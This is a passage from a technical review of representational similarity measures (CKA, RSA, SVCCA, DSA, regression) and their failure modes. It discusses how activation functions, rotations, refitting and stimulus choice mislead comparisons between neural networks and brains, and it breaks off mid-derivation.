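This difference disappears if the average positions of the two classes coincide. In an XOR task, the clusters sit at the corners of a square and diagonally opposite corners share a label. For example, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have label 1, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have label 0, so the inputs in each class sum to zero. If the slope were the same for every input, the four contributions to the weight update would cancel, and the update would not move the weights in any direction that predicts the labels. With either activation function, units instead became selective for individual clusters, and target alignment was low.

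Alleman and colleagues then moved the clusters gradually from the XOR arrangement to the equally spaced one. Tanh networks switched to a label-like geometry once the classes were even slightly linearly separable, whereas ReLU networks changed gradually. With more noise in the training inputs, the geometry of tanh networks became more like that of the inputs, because the noise hid the direction that separated the labels. So tanh and ReLU networks can produce similar or very different geometries, depending on the task and the noise.

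The effect also appeared in larger problems, with 8 and 32 clusters and various numbers of labels, and in the last layer of networks with 5 or 10 hidden layers, particularly on the harder of two tasks. Alleman and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network and the larger, standard ResNet-18 on the photograph datasets CIFAR-10 and STL-10, after merging the ten classes into five pairs. The effect had the same direction each time but varied in size.

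### CKA and RSA on the four clusters

CKA clearly separates these geometries, but it can rank them misleadingly. Suppose that a ReLU network has 1.5 times as much variance along the label direction as along each of the others, and that a tanh network trained on the same labels varies only along the label direction. Their CKA is 0.73. A second ReLU network, trained to divide the same four clusters into different pairs, has the same variance ratio for its own label direction. Its CKA with the first ReLU network is 0.94. CKA thus ranks a network that learned a different task as more similar to the first ReLU network than one that learned the same task. This happens whenever the variance ratio is less than about 2.

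RSA, by contrast, ranks the candidates correctly but doesn't detect the difference between the ReLU and tanh geometries. Each of these idealised networks has only two distances between clusters, a short one if they share a label and a long one if they don't. The ReLU and tanh networks trained on the same labels place the same pairs close together, so their RSA score is 1 with either Pearson or Spearman correlation. The second ReLU network places different pairs close together and scores −0.5.

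RSA subtracts the average distance before comparing, which removes the equal spacing that all the networks inherit from the inputs. CKA centres the activity but still counts this shared spacing as similarity. With more varied stimuli, the distances would take many values, and RSA would usually detect some difference too.

### Recurrent networks with the same fixed points

The hidden layer of these networks responds once to each input. A recurrent neural network (RNN) feeds its own state back into itself at every time step, so we can also ask whether two RNNs follow the same dynamics. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied this question with 2,880 networks per task in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They combined four RNN designs, two activation functions (ReLU and tanh), three sizes and four strengths of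 weight penalty, and trained each of the 96 configurations with 30 random seeds.

The first task was to remember the last pulse, positive or negative, on each of three input channels. The second was to produce a sine wave at a requested frequency. In the third, context-dependent integration, the network received two noisy signals and a cue, and had to add up only the cued signal over time.

The team used SVCCA to compare the networks' activity. SVCCA applies canonical correlation analysis to the principal components that carry most of the variance. The scores grouped the networks by design and by activation function in all three tasks. CKA gave similar results.

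The team then looked for *fixed points*, states in which a network stays as long as its input doesn't change. In the memory task, a representative network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three remembered pulses, with unstable points between them that route activity from one memory to another. The team turned each network's fixed points into a graph showing which points lead to which. These graphs were very similar across designs and activation functions, even though SVCCA separated the networks.

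The arrangement of fixed points did not vary systematically with the activation function in the sine-wave task either. It did vary in the context-dependent integration task, though all the networks integrated the signal along an approximate line of fixed points. The method made finding agreement somewhat more likely, because it could only compare networks with the same number of fixed points. In the memory task, the team discarded the networks with a different number, which were fewer than 10% of the total.

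SVCCA also failed a version of the ranking test. Maheswaranathan and colleagues gave trained and untrained RNNs the inputs of the integration task. A trained tanh network correlated more strongly with untrained networks, whether tanh or ReLU, than with a trained ReLU network. Across many RNNs, trained and untrained ReLU networks were on average more similar to each other than to tanh networks. SVCCA thus ranked networks that could not do the task above one that could, because the activation function affected the score more than training did.

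### Different circuits for the same task

Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, found that networks trained on the same task can reach different solutions when their activation functions differ. Researchers therefore can't assume that the choice of function is irrelevant when they model the brain. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, still describes networks trained on the same task as converging to dynamically equivalent solutions.

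They trained RNNs of 100 units with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh. For each function, they trained 100 networks with unrestricted connections and 100 that obeyed Dale's law, under which a unit either excites all the units it connects to or inhibits them all. They analysed the best 50 networks from each group of 100. In the main task, a network received evidence about motion and colour, and a cue indicated which of the two it should use to choose between left and right.

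Tanh networks formed a separate group whether Tolmachev and Engel compared activity over time, the tuning of single units or the positions of fixed points. (They describe the alignment of the activity as Procrustes in the main text but as linear regression in both directions in the methods.) Untrained networks with different activation functions already differed in activity and tuning, though their fixed points were largely indistinguishable. Training amplified the differences in activity and tuning. Comparing untrained networks therefore helps to show how much of a low similarity score comes from the activation function itself.

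To find out how the networks solved the task, Tolmachev and Engel fitted an eight-node circuit to each of the ten best networks of each kind. The circuits reproduced an average of 71% to 92% of the variance in activity, depending on the kind of network, and at least 95% of the variance in the required output. The circuits revealed two ways of ignoring the irrelevant evidence.

In ReLU and sigmoid networks, the cue inhibits the nodes that carry the irrelevant evidence. In tanh networks, the cue pushes those nodes to the upper flat part of the curve, where more input has no effect, and the relevant nodes to the lower flat part. The two groups' contributions to the output cancel until relevant evidence moves its nodes onto the steep part of the curve.

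Some made-up numbers show how these solutions differ. Suppose that the cue reduces an irrelevant ReLU node's input by 1. Evidence of strength 1 then produces no response, but evidence of strength 3 produces a response of 2. Now suppose that the cue instead raises an irrelevant tanh node's input to 2. The node then outputs 0.96, and evidence of any strength can raise this by at most 0.04.

Tolmachev and Engel tested this prediction by giving the networks irrelevant evidence stronger than any used in training. This evidence biased the choices of the ReLU and sigmoid networks but not those of the tanh networks. The result is strong evidence that the solutions differ, because it does not depend on a similarity score or on how well the small circuits fit. Irrelevant information also affects people, as in the Stroop task, where a written colour word interferes with naming the colour of its ink.

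Tolmachev and Engel point out that a graph of fixed points ignores where the points lie, so two networks can share a graph and still use different circuits. The two studies also agree more than their conclusions suggest. In the 2019 study, the graphs did depend on the activation function in one task, context-dependent integration, which closely resembles the motion and colour task.

The result for sigmoid is surprising, because sigmoid flattens at both ends, as tanh does. The version in these networks is in fact a rescaled tanh:

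$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-7.5x}} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\tanh(3.75x)$$

All four main measures are invariant to such a shift and uniform scaling, so they would give a perfect score if they compared the two sides of this equation on the same pre-activations after training. Any sigmoid network is also equivalent to a tanh network with rescaled weights and adjusted biases, so the different circuits must come from the set-up and the training.

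One likely reason is that training penalised the square of each unit's activity. A sigmoid unit can reduce this penalty only by moving towards the lower flat part of its curve, where its activity is near zero, like that of a ReLU unit below threshold. A tanh unit instead moves towards the steep middle of its curve. The networks also had no negative input or output weights, which restricts units whose activity can be negative differently from units whose activity cannot. Similarity between activation functions depends on the task too. In the other two tasks, which involved a threshold and remembering a number, sigmoid networks often differed as much from ReLU networks as from tanh networks.

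If networks with different activation functions reach the same solution, this may reflect how researchers train them, and a brain could still solve the task in another way. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) argues that training favours simple solutions, sometimes so strongly that different networks arrive at effectively the same one.

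### Comparing the dynamics directly

If activity can differ while the dynamics agree, a measure of the dynamics themselves might avoid the problem. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA) for this purpose. It fits a large linear system to each network's activity over time, with matrices $F$ and $G$ that predict the next step from the current one. It then looks for the rotation or reflection $Q$ that makes the matrices most alike:

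$$d(F,G) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert G - QFQ^{-1}\rVert_F$$

Monotone distortion also affects DSA. Suppose a single unit's activity halves at every step, from 8 to 4, 2 and 1. A recording that squares the activity gives 64, 16, 4 and 1, which falls by a factor of four at every step. Squaring is strictly monotone for positive numbers, so both sequences describe the same process. But the fitted matrices are the single numbers 1/2 and 1/4, and a rotation or reflection can't change a single number here, so the DSA distance is 0.25.

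Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, ran a larger test of the same kind. They started with a system that moves steadily towards a resting value and made a second system by passing its states through a strictly increasing, wavy function. The DSA distance, scaled for the size of the matrices, was zero without the distortion and rose to between 0.5 and 0.8 as the function became more curved. They also show that DSA can fail to distinguish different systems, because their linear descriptions can match even if no relabelling of states turns one into the other.

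Their alternative searches only for matches that a real relabelling of the states could produce. Its distance never rose above about 0.08 in this test, but they gave it a family of functions that contained the right one. With two trained networks, nobody knows in advance which family to use, and one that is too broad could bring back the excessive flexibility described earlier.

### Two readings of a low score

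A low score between a ReLU network and a tanh network is therefore ambiguous. In the three-channel memory task, networks with a low score had the same arrangement of fixed points, whereas in the motion and colour task, they had circuits that behaved differently outside the training range. Even a shared activation function would not remove the ambiguity, since Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, constructed ReLU networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated tables of inner products.

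Comparing pre-activations can help explain a low score between the networks' outputs. If the pre-activations match as well as those of two networks trained from different seeds with the same activation function, the difference in activation functions probably accounts for most of the low score. If they don't, the networks have learned different representations, but they may still use the same overall solution. Testing them on inputs outside the training range is more informative, provided that the suspected solutions would produce different behaviour there, as inhibition and saturation did.

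## Tests in which the correct answer is known

When two trained networks get a low similarity score, nobody knows what the correct score is. Researchers can avoid this problem with a version of the ranking test in which they treat a known system as if it were unknown and check whether a measure picks it out from several candidates.

Kornblith and colleagues ran an early test of this kind when they used CKA to match layers across networks with different seeds. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) point out that the flexible methods that failed this test, such as regression, were not evaluated on held-out data, so overfitting could explain the failure.

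### Networks in place of a brain

In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) replaced the brain with artificial networks. They used six architectures: three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), a recurrent network (CORnet-S), a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. Each served in turn as the hidden target. The candidates were the same six architectures, with the matching one trained from a different seed, except for the MLP-Mixer, whose matching candidate had identical weights. They sampled 3,000 units from each target layer, used 3,200 images of synthetic objects and took each candidate's best-scoring layer. The task was much easier than any comparison with a real brain, because there was no noise and the right architecture was among the candidates.

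Ridge regression identified the right architecture for most target layers, but for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a wrong architecture had the highest median score. Some layers of ResNet18 matched CORnet-S best, which would lead a researcher to infer recurrent connections in a network that has none. CKA ranked the right architecture first for every target, although some other architectures scored nearly as high. The margin grew when the group used every unit in the target layer.

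No candidate model will have exactly the brain's architecture, so the group also ran a harder version of the test. They left out the target's own architecture and tested only whether 12 convolutional networks scored differently from 14 transformers. The table shows the number of target layers at which the two classes' scores did not differ significantly.

| Target | CKA | Regression |
|---|---|---|
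| VGG13 (convolutional) | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 (convolutional) | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 7 | 1 |

CKA therefore lost its advantage once the exact answer was missing.

The stimuli mattered too. Han and colleagues measured their effect with an identifiability index,

$$I = \frac{s_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{true}} + \bar{s}_{\text{other}}}$$

where $s_{\text{true}}$ is the score of the right architecture and $\bar{s}_{\text{other}}$ is the average score of the others. Photographs and synthetic objects gave a higher index than images of texture and noise for every target, even in early layers. But there were only 135 texture and noise images, compared with at least 3,000 of each other kind, so the number of images may explain part of the difference. The index can also be positive when identification fails. If the right architecture scores 0.80 and the others score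 0.82, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.60, the index is 0.11, although a wrong architecture came first.

Surprisingly, AlexNet predicted recordings from the monkey visual cortex about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, or slightly better, and the other architectures gave similar results. This cannot mean that the brain is as close to AlexNet as a second AlexNet is. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because recorded sites and network units differ in how predictable they are. The activation function may also lower the score between two AlexNets, even though the model is correct. In the Stanford experiments, two AlexNets with different seeds looked less alike under linear regression after the activation function, which was softplus in the later networks, than before it. AlexNet's usual ReLU could have a similar effect here.

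Scores for real recordings also differ very little between architectures. In three of the four visual areas that Han and colleagues examined, the standard deviation across models was below 0.03. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that changing a single network's weights without changing its function can move its score for the inferior temporal cortex by as much as the whole gap between architectures. A small lead on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence for an architecture.

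### Simulated human choices

Avitan and Golan asked whether a known model can be recovered from behaviour. They used the THINGS odd-one-out dataset, in which people saw three photographs of objects and chose the one that fitted least well with the others. To predict the choices, a researcher multiplies a network's representation matrix $X$ by a fitted matrix $W$ and computes the inner products between images, $S = XWW^\top X^\top$. The probability of choosing image $a$ from images $a$, $b$ and $c$ is then

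$$p(a) = \frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T} + e^{S_{ac}/T} + e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

so the likeliest choice is the image left out of the most similar pair. The constant $T$ sets how variable the choices are.

The simulation had four steps:

1. Fit 20 vision networks to about 4.5 million human choices, and adjust $T$ so that each network's simulated choices vary as much as people's.
2. Pick one fitted network and generate artificial choices from it.
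3. Fit all 20 networks to the artificial choices from scratch, including the one that generated them.
4. Check which network best predicts choices about new images.

Random guessing would find the right network 5% of the time.

| Artificial choices used for fitting | Right network ranked first |
|---|---|
| Thousands | Under 20% |
| About 100,000 | Under 50% |
| 4.2 million | Under 80% |

With ten more networks, recovery levelled off near 70%. Even the right kind of training objective was identified only 73.7% of the time, and the right type of architecture only 70.3%.

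Refitting makes different networks alike because $W$ can change how much each feature counts. Here is a made-up example with two features, whether an object is alive and whether it is large.

| Image | Network A | Network B | Network B, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 2, −1 | 1, −2 | 2, −1 |
| Elephant | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Truck | −2, 1 | −1, 2 | −2, 1 |

Network A gives most weight to being alive, so the mouse and elephant are the most similar pair and the truck is the odd one out. Network B gives most weight to size, so the mouse is the odd one out. If A generated the choices, fitting B to them doubles B's first feature and halves its second. The two networks then make identical predictions for every image, including new ones, so a held-out test cannot distinguish them. The same happens whenever $X_B = X_A M$ for an invertible matrix $M$, because $W_B = M^{-1}W_A$ gives both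 networks the same $S$.

Real networks don't have exactly the same features, which is why recovery improved with more data. Networks whose distances between images had changed most when fitted to people were harder to recover, since other networks could predict their artificial choices more easily. Networks with more effective dimensions after fitting were also harder to recover. Giving every network the same number of fitted parameters did not help. A version of OpenAI's CLIP was repeatedly selected as the best match for data that other networks had generated. These errors were systematic, so repeating the experiment would not average them out.

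Restricting $W$ made the right network easier to identify but made predictions of real human choices less accurate. Avitan and Golan caution that this trade-off may be more or less severe for neural recordings, which contain many continuous responses per stimulus.

Flexible maps can also raise the score above the true similarity. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) tested this on artificial representations with a preset correlation. On new data, alignment by rotation recovered the correlation with an average error of −0.004. Scaling each dimension separately overshot by 0.038 on average, and an unrestricted linear map by 0.063. In another simulation, in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026), a highly flexible alignment raised the score above the true agreement. In the first test, the linear map's scores still rose with the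 true correlation, so overshooting need not change a ranking. The ranking goes wrong when flexibility raises some candidates' scores more than others'.

### Separating families of networks

Another kind of test uses many networks and checks whether a measure groups them correctly. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, compared 35 vision networks from six families, defined by architecture and by whether training used labels. The group added more measures in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026). They summarised the separation between families as

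$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{within}} - \mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma^2_{\text{within}} + \sigma^2_{\text{between}})/2}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the similarity scores within a family or between families. The table gives $d'$ from the 2026 study, and the silhouette score and AUC from the 2025 study. AUC is the probability that a random pair from the same family scores higher than a random pair from different families.

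| Measure | $d'$ | Silhouette | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 | | |
| Soft matching | 3.59 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.09 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 1.55 | | |
| SVCCA | 1.02 | | |

Among the methods that fit a map, the stricter ones separated families better. This appears to conflict with *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025), where soft matching did poorly at separating the layers of networks with different seeds because even corresponding layers scored low.

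Thobani and colleagues used the silhouette score, which depends on how close matching representations are in absolute terms. The other group used $d'$, which depends only on how large the gap is relative to the spread of the scores. The table shows the earlier made-up example of a strict and a flexible measure, with dissimilarities converted to similarity scores and standard deviations added. Which measure is better now depends on the criterion.

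| | Average score within groups | Average score between groups | Standard deviation | $d'$ | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict measure | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.125 |
| Flexible measure | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.6 |

The strict measure has the lower silhouette score, but its scores vary so little that the groups hardly overlap, so its $d'$ is higher.

The formulas are only part of the explanation, since soft matching also beat linear predictivity on the silhouette score in the 2025 family study. The tasks also differed. Two seeds of one architecture can mix the same features differently, so a measure must tolerate mixing to recognise a matching layer. To separate families, it helps to detect differences that a linear map would remove. Both groups also analysed the Natural Scenes Dataset, an fMRI collection. Thobani and colleagues found that ridge regression separated visual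 areas better than soft matching, whereas Wu and colleagues found that linear predictivity separated them less well. Besides the criterion, a likely reason is that Wu and colleagues used regression without a penalty, which overfits easily with many voxels and few images.

Both criteria also depend on the scale of the scores. Thobani and colleagues found that the Zippering Transform separated layers better than RSA, and that its lead grew when they squared the RSA scores to make them comparable with $R^2$. Squaring positive scores does not change which of two candidates ranks higher. AUC uses only the order of the scores, so it is closest to the ranking test. By AUC, soft matching and Procrustes are almost tied, at 0.899 and 0.898.

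Family labels are a weaker standard than a hidden system. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that expecting families to cluster is a human intuition, and that networks from different families may converge. Some of the separation between families could also come from their activation functions. The older convolutional networks use ReLU, while the transformers mostly use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that dips slightly below zero and so isn't quite monotone. Activation functions can't be the only cause, because RSA and soft matching also separated convolutional networks trained with labels from those trained without them.

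The results provide little evidence about whether ranking the distances helps. The 2025 study describes RSA with Spearman's correlation and the 2026 study with Pearson's, but both report a $d'$ of 3.95. Either the choice of correlation made no difference at this precision or one of the descriptions is wrong.

### Vowels as an outside reference

In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) used the acoustics of vowels as a standard independent of the systems they compared. Vowels differ mainly in their first two formants, the lowest resonant frequencies of the vocal tract. Standard signal processing can measure both from a recording, so each vowel can be plotted as a point on a plane. The distances between these points show how a representation should arrange the vowels if it follows their acoustics.

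The authors tested 27 representations on recordings in 15 languages. The representations included trained speech networks, untrained networks and simple spectral features computed without learning. The authors scored each representation against the vowel distances with Spearman RSA. The median score was 0.90 for trained speech and audio networks, 0.85 for spectral features and 0.50 for untrained networks.

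They then varied which vowels entered the comparison by drawing 500 random sets of five from the 28 English vowel categories in their data. On average, a large trained speech network scored 0.0545 higher than spectral features. But this gap differed by 0.146 on average between two random sets, more than two and a half times the average gap. If the gaps were normally distributed, the spectral features would score higher in about a third of the sets.

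The number of vowels barely changed the average gap, which differed by 0.005 between five vowels and all 28. The result was more stable with more vowels, as the standard deviation across sets fell from 0.144 for five vowels to 0.023 for 20.

Rankings of several representations varied less across vowel sets than the gap between two representations did. For the 16 trained and spectral representations, rankings from two random sets of 14 English vowels had an average correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.64 between the RSA and Procrustes rankings on the full English set. With five vowels per set, the correlation between sets fell to 0.31. The choice of vowels therefore changed the ranking more than the choice of measure did with five vowels, but less with 14.

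The grouping of stimuli into categories also affects the scores. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 on average and those of the six strongest by only 0.03. The size of these effects may be specific to English vowels, but every study that averages stimuli into categories has to choose how to group them.

The reference itself contains a monotone transformation, because the paper converts formant frequencies from hertz to Bark, a scale that follows how people hear pitch differences. A 300-hertz step covers about 2.7 Bark starting at 300 hertz, but only about 0.9 Bark starting at 2,000 hertz. The conversion keeps the order of the vowels on each formant but changes the distances between them. The paper lists the choice of units among the choices it did not examine. Repeating the analysis in hertz would be an easy test of a known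 monotone distortion, though with only two coordinates.

### What these tests leave out

None of these studies directly tests a monotone function applied to individual units. Han and colleagues changed the whole architecture, so their results are relevant only by analogy. Avitan and Golan tested linear flexibility. Applying a strictly increasing function to the similarities in $S$ would not change the most likely choice in their task, but such a function acts on relations between stimuli, not on individual units. Wu and colleagues compared families in which activation functions varied along with much else, and Khaous and Wisniewski used only one monotone conversion and did not vary it.

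Thobani and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They knew the activation function and found that undoing it improved the separation of layers, but they did not vary how nonlinear the function was. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark that applies six tests to 24 measures, establishes some of its correct answers by deliberately training networks under different conditions. This changes what the networks learn, whereas a direct test would change only how their units encode it.

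### A direct test

A direct test would apply known distortions of increasing strength and compare the distorted copy with candidates that really are different:

1. Record the pre-activations of one layer for several thousand images. This is the hidden system $X$.
2. Make distorted copies by applying $\exp(\sigma x)$ to every unit, with $\sigma$ rising from near 0 to 2. Use the same strength for all units in one version and different strengths in another. Add ReLU and rounding to see the effect of losing information.
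3. Add true rivals with the same number of units, such as a neighbouring layer, a network trained on another task, and copies of $X$ in which unrelated units replace a known share. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) matched the number of features in this way when comparing regression with RSA.
4. Add copies with noise or missing units that get the same regression score as a distorted copy. These show whether any combination of measures can attribute a low score to the distortion.
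5. Record how often each measure ranks the distorted copy above every rival at each strength.

The earlier population of independent normal units gives a testable prediction. The table assumes that the rival shares 80% of its units with $X$, that its other units are unrelated to $X$, and that the number of stimuli is unlimited. It shows how strong the exponential distortion must be before the rival scores as more similar to $X$ than the distorted copy does. The last column gives the response to a stimulus two standard deviations above the mean, divided by the response to one at the mean, to show how sharply responses rise at that distortion strength.

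| Measure | $\sigma$ at which the rival overtakes | Ratio of responses |
|---|---|---|
| RSA on squared distances | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Regression and CKA | 0.66 | 3.7 |
| Procrustes and soft matching | 0.91 | 6.2 |
| Soft matching on ranks | Never | |

RSA has almost the same threshold with Pearson's and Spearman's correlation if the population is large. Trained layers could give a different order, because many units may respond to the same few dimensions of the stimuli. Spearman RSA could then tolerate much stronger distortion. The experiment should therefore vary the number of units relative to the dimension of the stimulus set, and include copies in which a rotation mixes the units before the distortion, since matching by ranks would fail on those.

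If a saturating recording distorts the hidden system instead of a candidate, it lowers every candidate's score. In the example with independent units, the right candidate would stay ahead of the 80% rival at any strength of distortion under all of these measures. A rival could still win if its own units saturated similarly, so the experiment should include rivals with the same distortion as the hidden system.

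Replacing the exact copy with the same layer from another seed, as in Lin's layer-identification test, and adding realistic noise would bring the test closer to real recordings. So would repeating it with different stimuli. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) used simulations to measure how often the right model was recovered with each of three families of stimuli. The same calculation could show, before anyone records from a brain, which images best separate a distorted copy from a true rival.

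## Networks with matching scores but different internal organisation

A similarity score can also be wrong in the opposite direction, indicating that two networks are alike when they work differently. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) built such networks in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*. They trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST and examined the 800 units just before the output. They added a clustering loss when training 20 of the networks and left it out for another 20. The loss groups units by preferred digit, then rewards similar responses within groups and different responses between them. Both kinds of network classified about 98.5% of digits correctly.

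The table compares each kind of network with ordinary ones.

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Clustered networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, Spearman | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes $R^2$ | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Organisation of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

None of the differences in the first three rows is significant. The last row compares the shapes of two clouds of points, where each point is a unit and units that respond alike are close together. The comparison uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which is based on the pairing of units that makes the distances within one cloud best match those within the other.

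The drop to 0.502 mainly confirms that the loss worked, because the loss acts on the same response profiles that the measure compares. Bertram and colleagues therefore also examined how the networks produce their answers, by estimating how much each unit contributes to the output for each digit. In ordinary networks, the contributions were as spread out as if about 370 units shared them equally, compared with about 320 in clustered networks. The clustered networks also used less similar sets of units for different digits.

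The evidence for a difference in behaviour is weaker. On heavily blurred digits, the clustered networks averaged 28% correct and the ordinary ones 32%. This difference is significant only when the results for several levels of blur are pooled, and the clustered networks were already slightly less accurate on sharp images.

### The role of rotation

RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance are all invariant to rotation, which can turn specialised units into mixed ones. Here is a made-up example with two units per network.

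| Stimulus | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Digit 1 | 0, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Blank | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In network A, each unit responds to one digit. In network B, the first unit responds most to digit 1, less to the blank and not at all to digit 0, while the second responds to either digit. B's responses are a copy of A's, rotated, shifted and enlarged by a factor of 1.41, so all three measures give a perfect score. Soft matching, which pairs individual units, gives 0.68. Bertram and colleagues did not include it, but it would be a natural check.

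Changes in these scores therefore don't reliably reflect changes in what each unit does. A strictly monotone function lowers the score even though it leaves a digit-0 unit most responsive to digit 0, while a rotation can eliminate such units without changing the score.

The real networks were not exact rotations of one another. In a separate series of networks with increasingly strong clustering, the RSA score against the unclustered network fell from 0.997 at the weakest setting to 0.968 at the setting used above and 0.897 at the strongest. The 0.997 is so high that these networks probably shared a random seed. If so, RSA was sensitive to the clustering, but at the setting used above the clustering lowered the score less than a new seed does, which brings it to 0.958. Only the strongest clustering lowered it further than that.

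Small samples of neurons can also score highly despite differences in organisation. From recordings of 1,139 cells in the mouse retina, Bertram and colleagues chose two samples of about 100 cells, one spread across all the response types and the other bunched into ten groups of similar cells. The spread-out sample had an RSA score of 0.89 with the full population, and the bunched sample had a score of 0.95. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a sample, or a model, contains the full range of cell types.

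### One function, many hidden layers

Two networks can also compute exactly the same function with different distances between stimuli. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom goes in networks with one hidden layer and no activation function. Such a network computes $\hat y = W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$W_2W_1 = (W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)$$

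so the hidden activity can change from $h$ to $Qh$ without any effect on the output. The hidden layer can also carry input features that the task does not need, provided that the output weights cancel them. Together, these freedoms allow almost any arrangement of the stimuli. Braun and colleagues illustrate this with a network that classifies items in a hierarchy while its hidden activity traces the outline of an elephant.

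Suppose that a task needs two uncorrelated features of equal variance. One network passes both on at the same strength. Another multiplies the first feature by five in its hidden layer and divides it by five at the output. The CKA between the two hidden layers is 0.73, the same as between a population of independent normal units and its rectified copy. But these hidden layers differ only by a linear scaling, and the two networks compute the same function.

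Braun and colleagues asked what could force networks to use a geometry that reflects the task. Good performance on new data does not, and neither does robustness to noise in the input, because both depend only on the product $W_2W_1$. Robustness to noise in the weights does. If the noise in the two layers is suitably scaled, it raises the expected error in proportion to

$$\lVert H\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$$

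where $H$ is the hidden activity for all stimuli. Errors in the output weights do more damage when hidden activity is strong, and errors in the input weights do more damage when the output weights are large. In the two-feature example, the first feature contributes $1 + 1 = 2$ to this sum if the network leaves its strength unchanged, but $25 + 0.04$ if the network multiplies and then divides it by five.

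Minimising the sum fixes the inner products between stimuli, so RSA and CKA depend on the task instead of on an arbitrary choice of weights. The hidden layer can still rotate, so even in these robust linear networks, a perfect RSA score would not determine what any single unit responds to.

Braun and colleagues simulated networks whose weights changed at random but always solved the same task. RSA scores involving unconstrained networks drifted even though the function never changed. Linear predictivity depended more on which constraints the two networks satisfied than on whether they computed the same function. It was lowest when a constrained network was used to predict an unconstrained one, because the unconstrained network had extra features.

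ReLU networks have less freedom to mix units, but their internal activity can still vary in other ways without affecting the output. For example, a network can contain units whose outgoing weights are zero, and a similarity measure still counts their activity. Braun and colleagues also took a trained ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units and reshaped its activity for 1,024 digits into a picture of two elephants, without changing how it classified any of the training images.

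Networks can have matching scores but different internal organisation, though ordinary training may rarely produce such networks. Training from small initial weights gave the same ReLU network a geometry that reflected the digit classes. Adding units with no outgoing weights, or rescaling existing units, made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights. Networks that learn under similar constraints may therefore share a geometry for reasons beyond computing the same function.

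### Features that vary together

The choice of stimuli can make two networks match even if they respond to different things. Suppose one represents only whether an image shows an animal or a vehicle, and the other represents only whether the background is grass or road. If every animal stands on grass and every vehicle on a road, the two networks have identical RDMs and an RSA score of 1. CKA, Procrustes and regression would also show a perfect match.

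Now use four images that combine each object with each background.

| Pair of images | Distance, object network | Distance, background network |
|---|---|---|
| Same object, different background (2 pairs) | 0 | 1 |
| Different object, same background (2 pairs) | 1 | 0 |
| Both different (2 pairs) | 1 | 1 |

The RSA score falls to −0.5. Braun and colleagues cite work by Dujmović and colleagues on this kind of confounding. Using more images, more neurons or a measure with different invariances does not help if the features still vary together. The remedy is to choose stimuli that separate the features, which requires some idea of what the alternative features might be.

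### What a linear reader can extract

Whether any of these matches is misleading depends on what it is meant to show. Often the aim is to show that the same information is available to the next layer or brain area. A simple model of that next stage is a linear reader, which estimates a target from a weighted sum of the units.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams show in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that CKA measures the average agreement between such readers:

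1. Choose a target $z$, a list with one number for each of the $n$ stimuli.
2. For each system, choose the weights $w$ that make the readout $Xw$ agree best with the target, minus a penalty on large weights. This means maximising $\frac{1}{n}z^\top Xw - \frac{b}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, where $b$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is $w = X^\top z/(nb)$.
3. The readout from $X$ is then proportional to $XX^\top z$, and the readout from $Y$ to $YY^\top z$. Their inner product is proportional to $z^\top XX^\top YY^\top z$.
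4. Average over random targets whose values are uncorrelated across stimuli and have equal variance. The result is proportional to $\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2$, the numerator of CKA.

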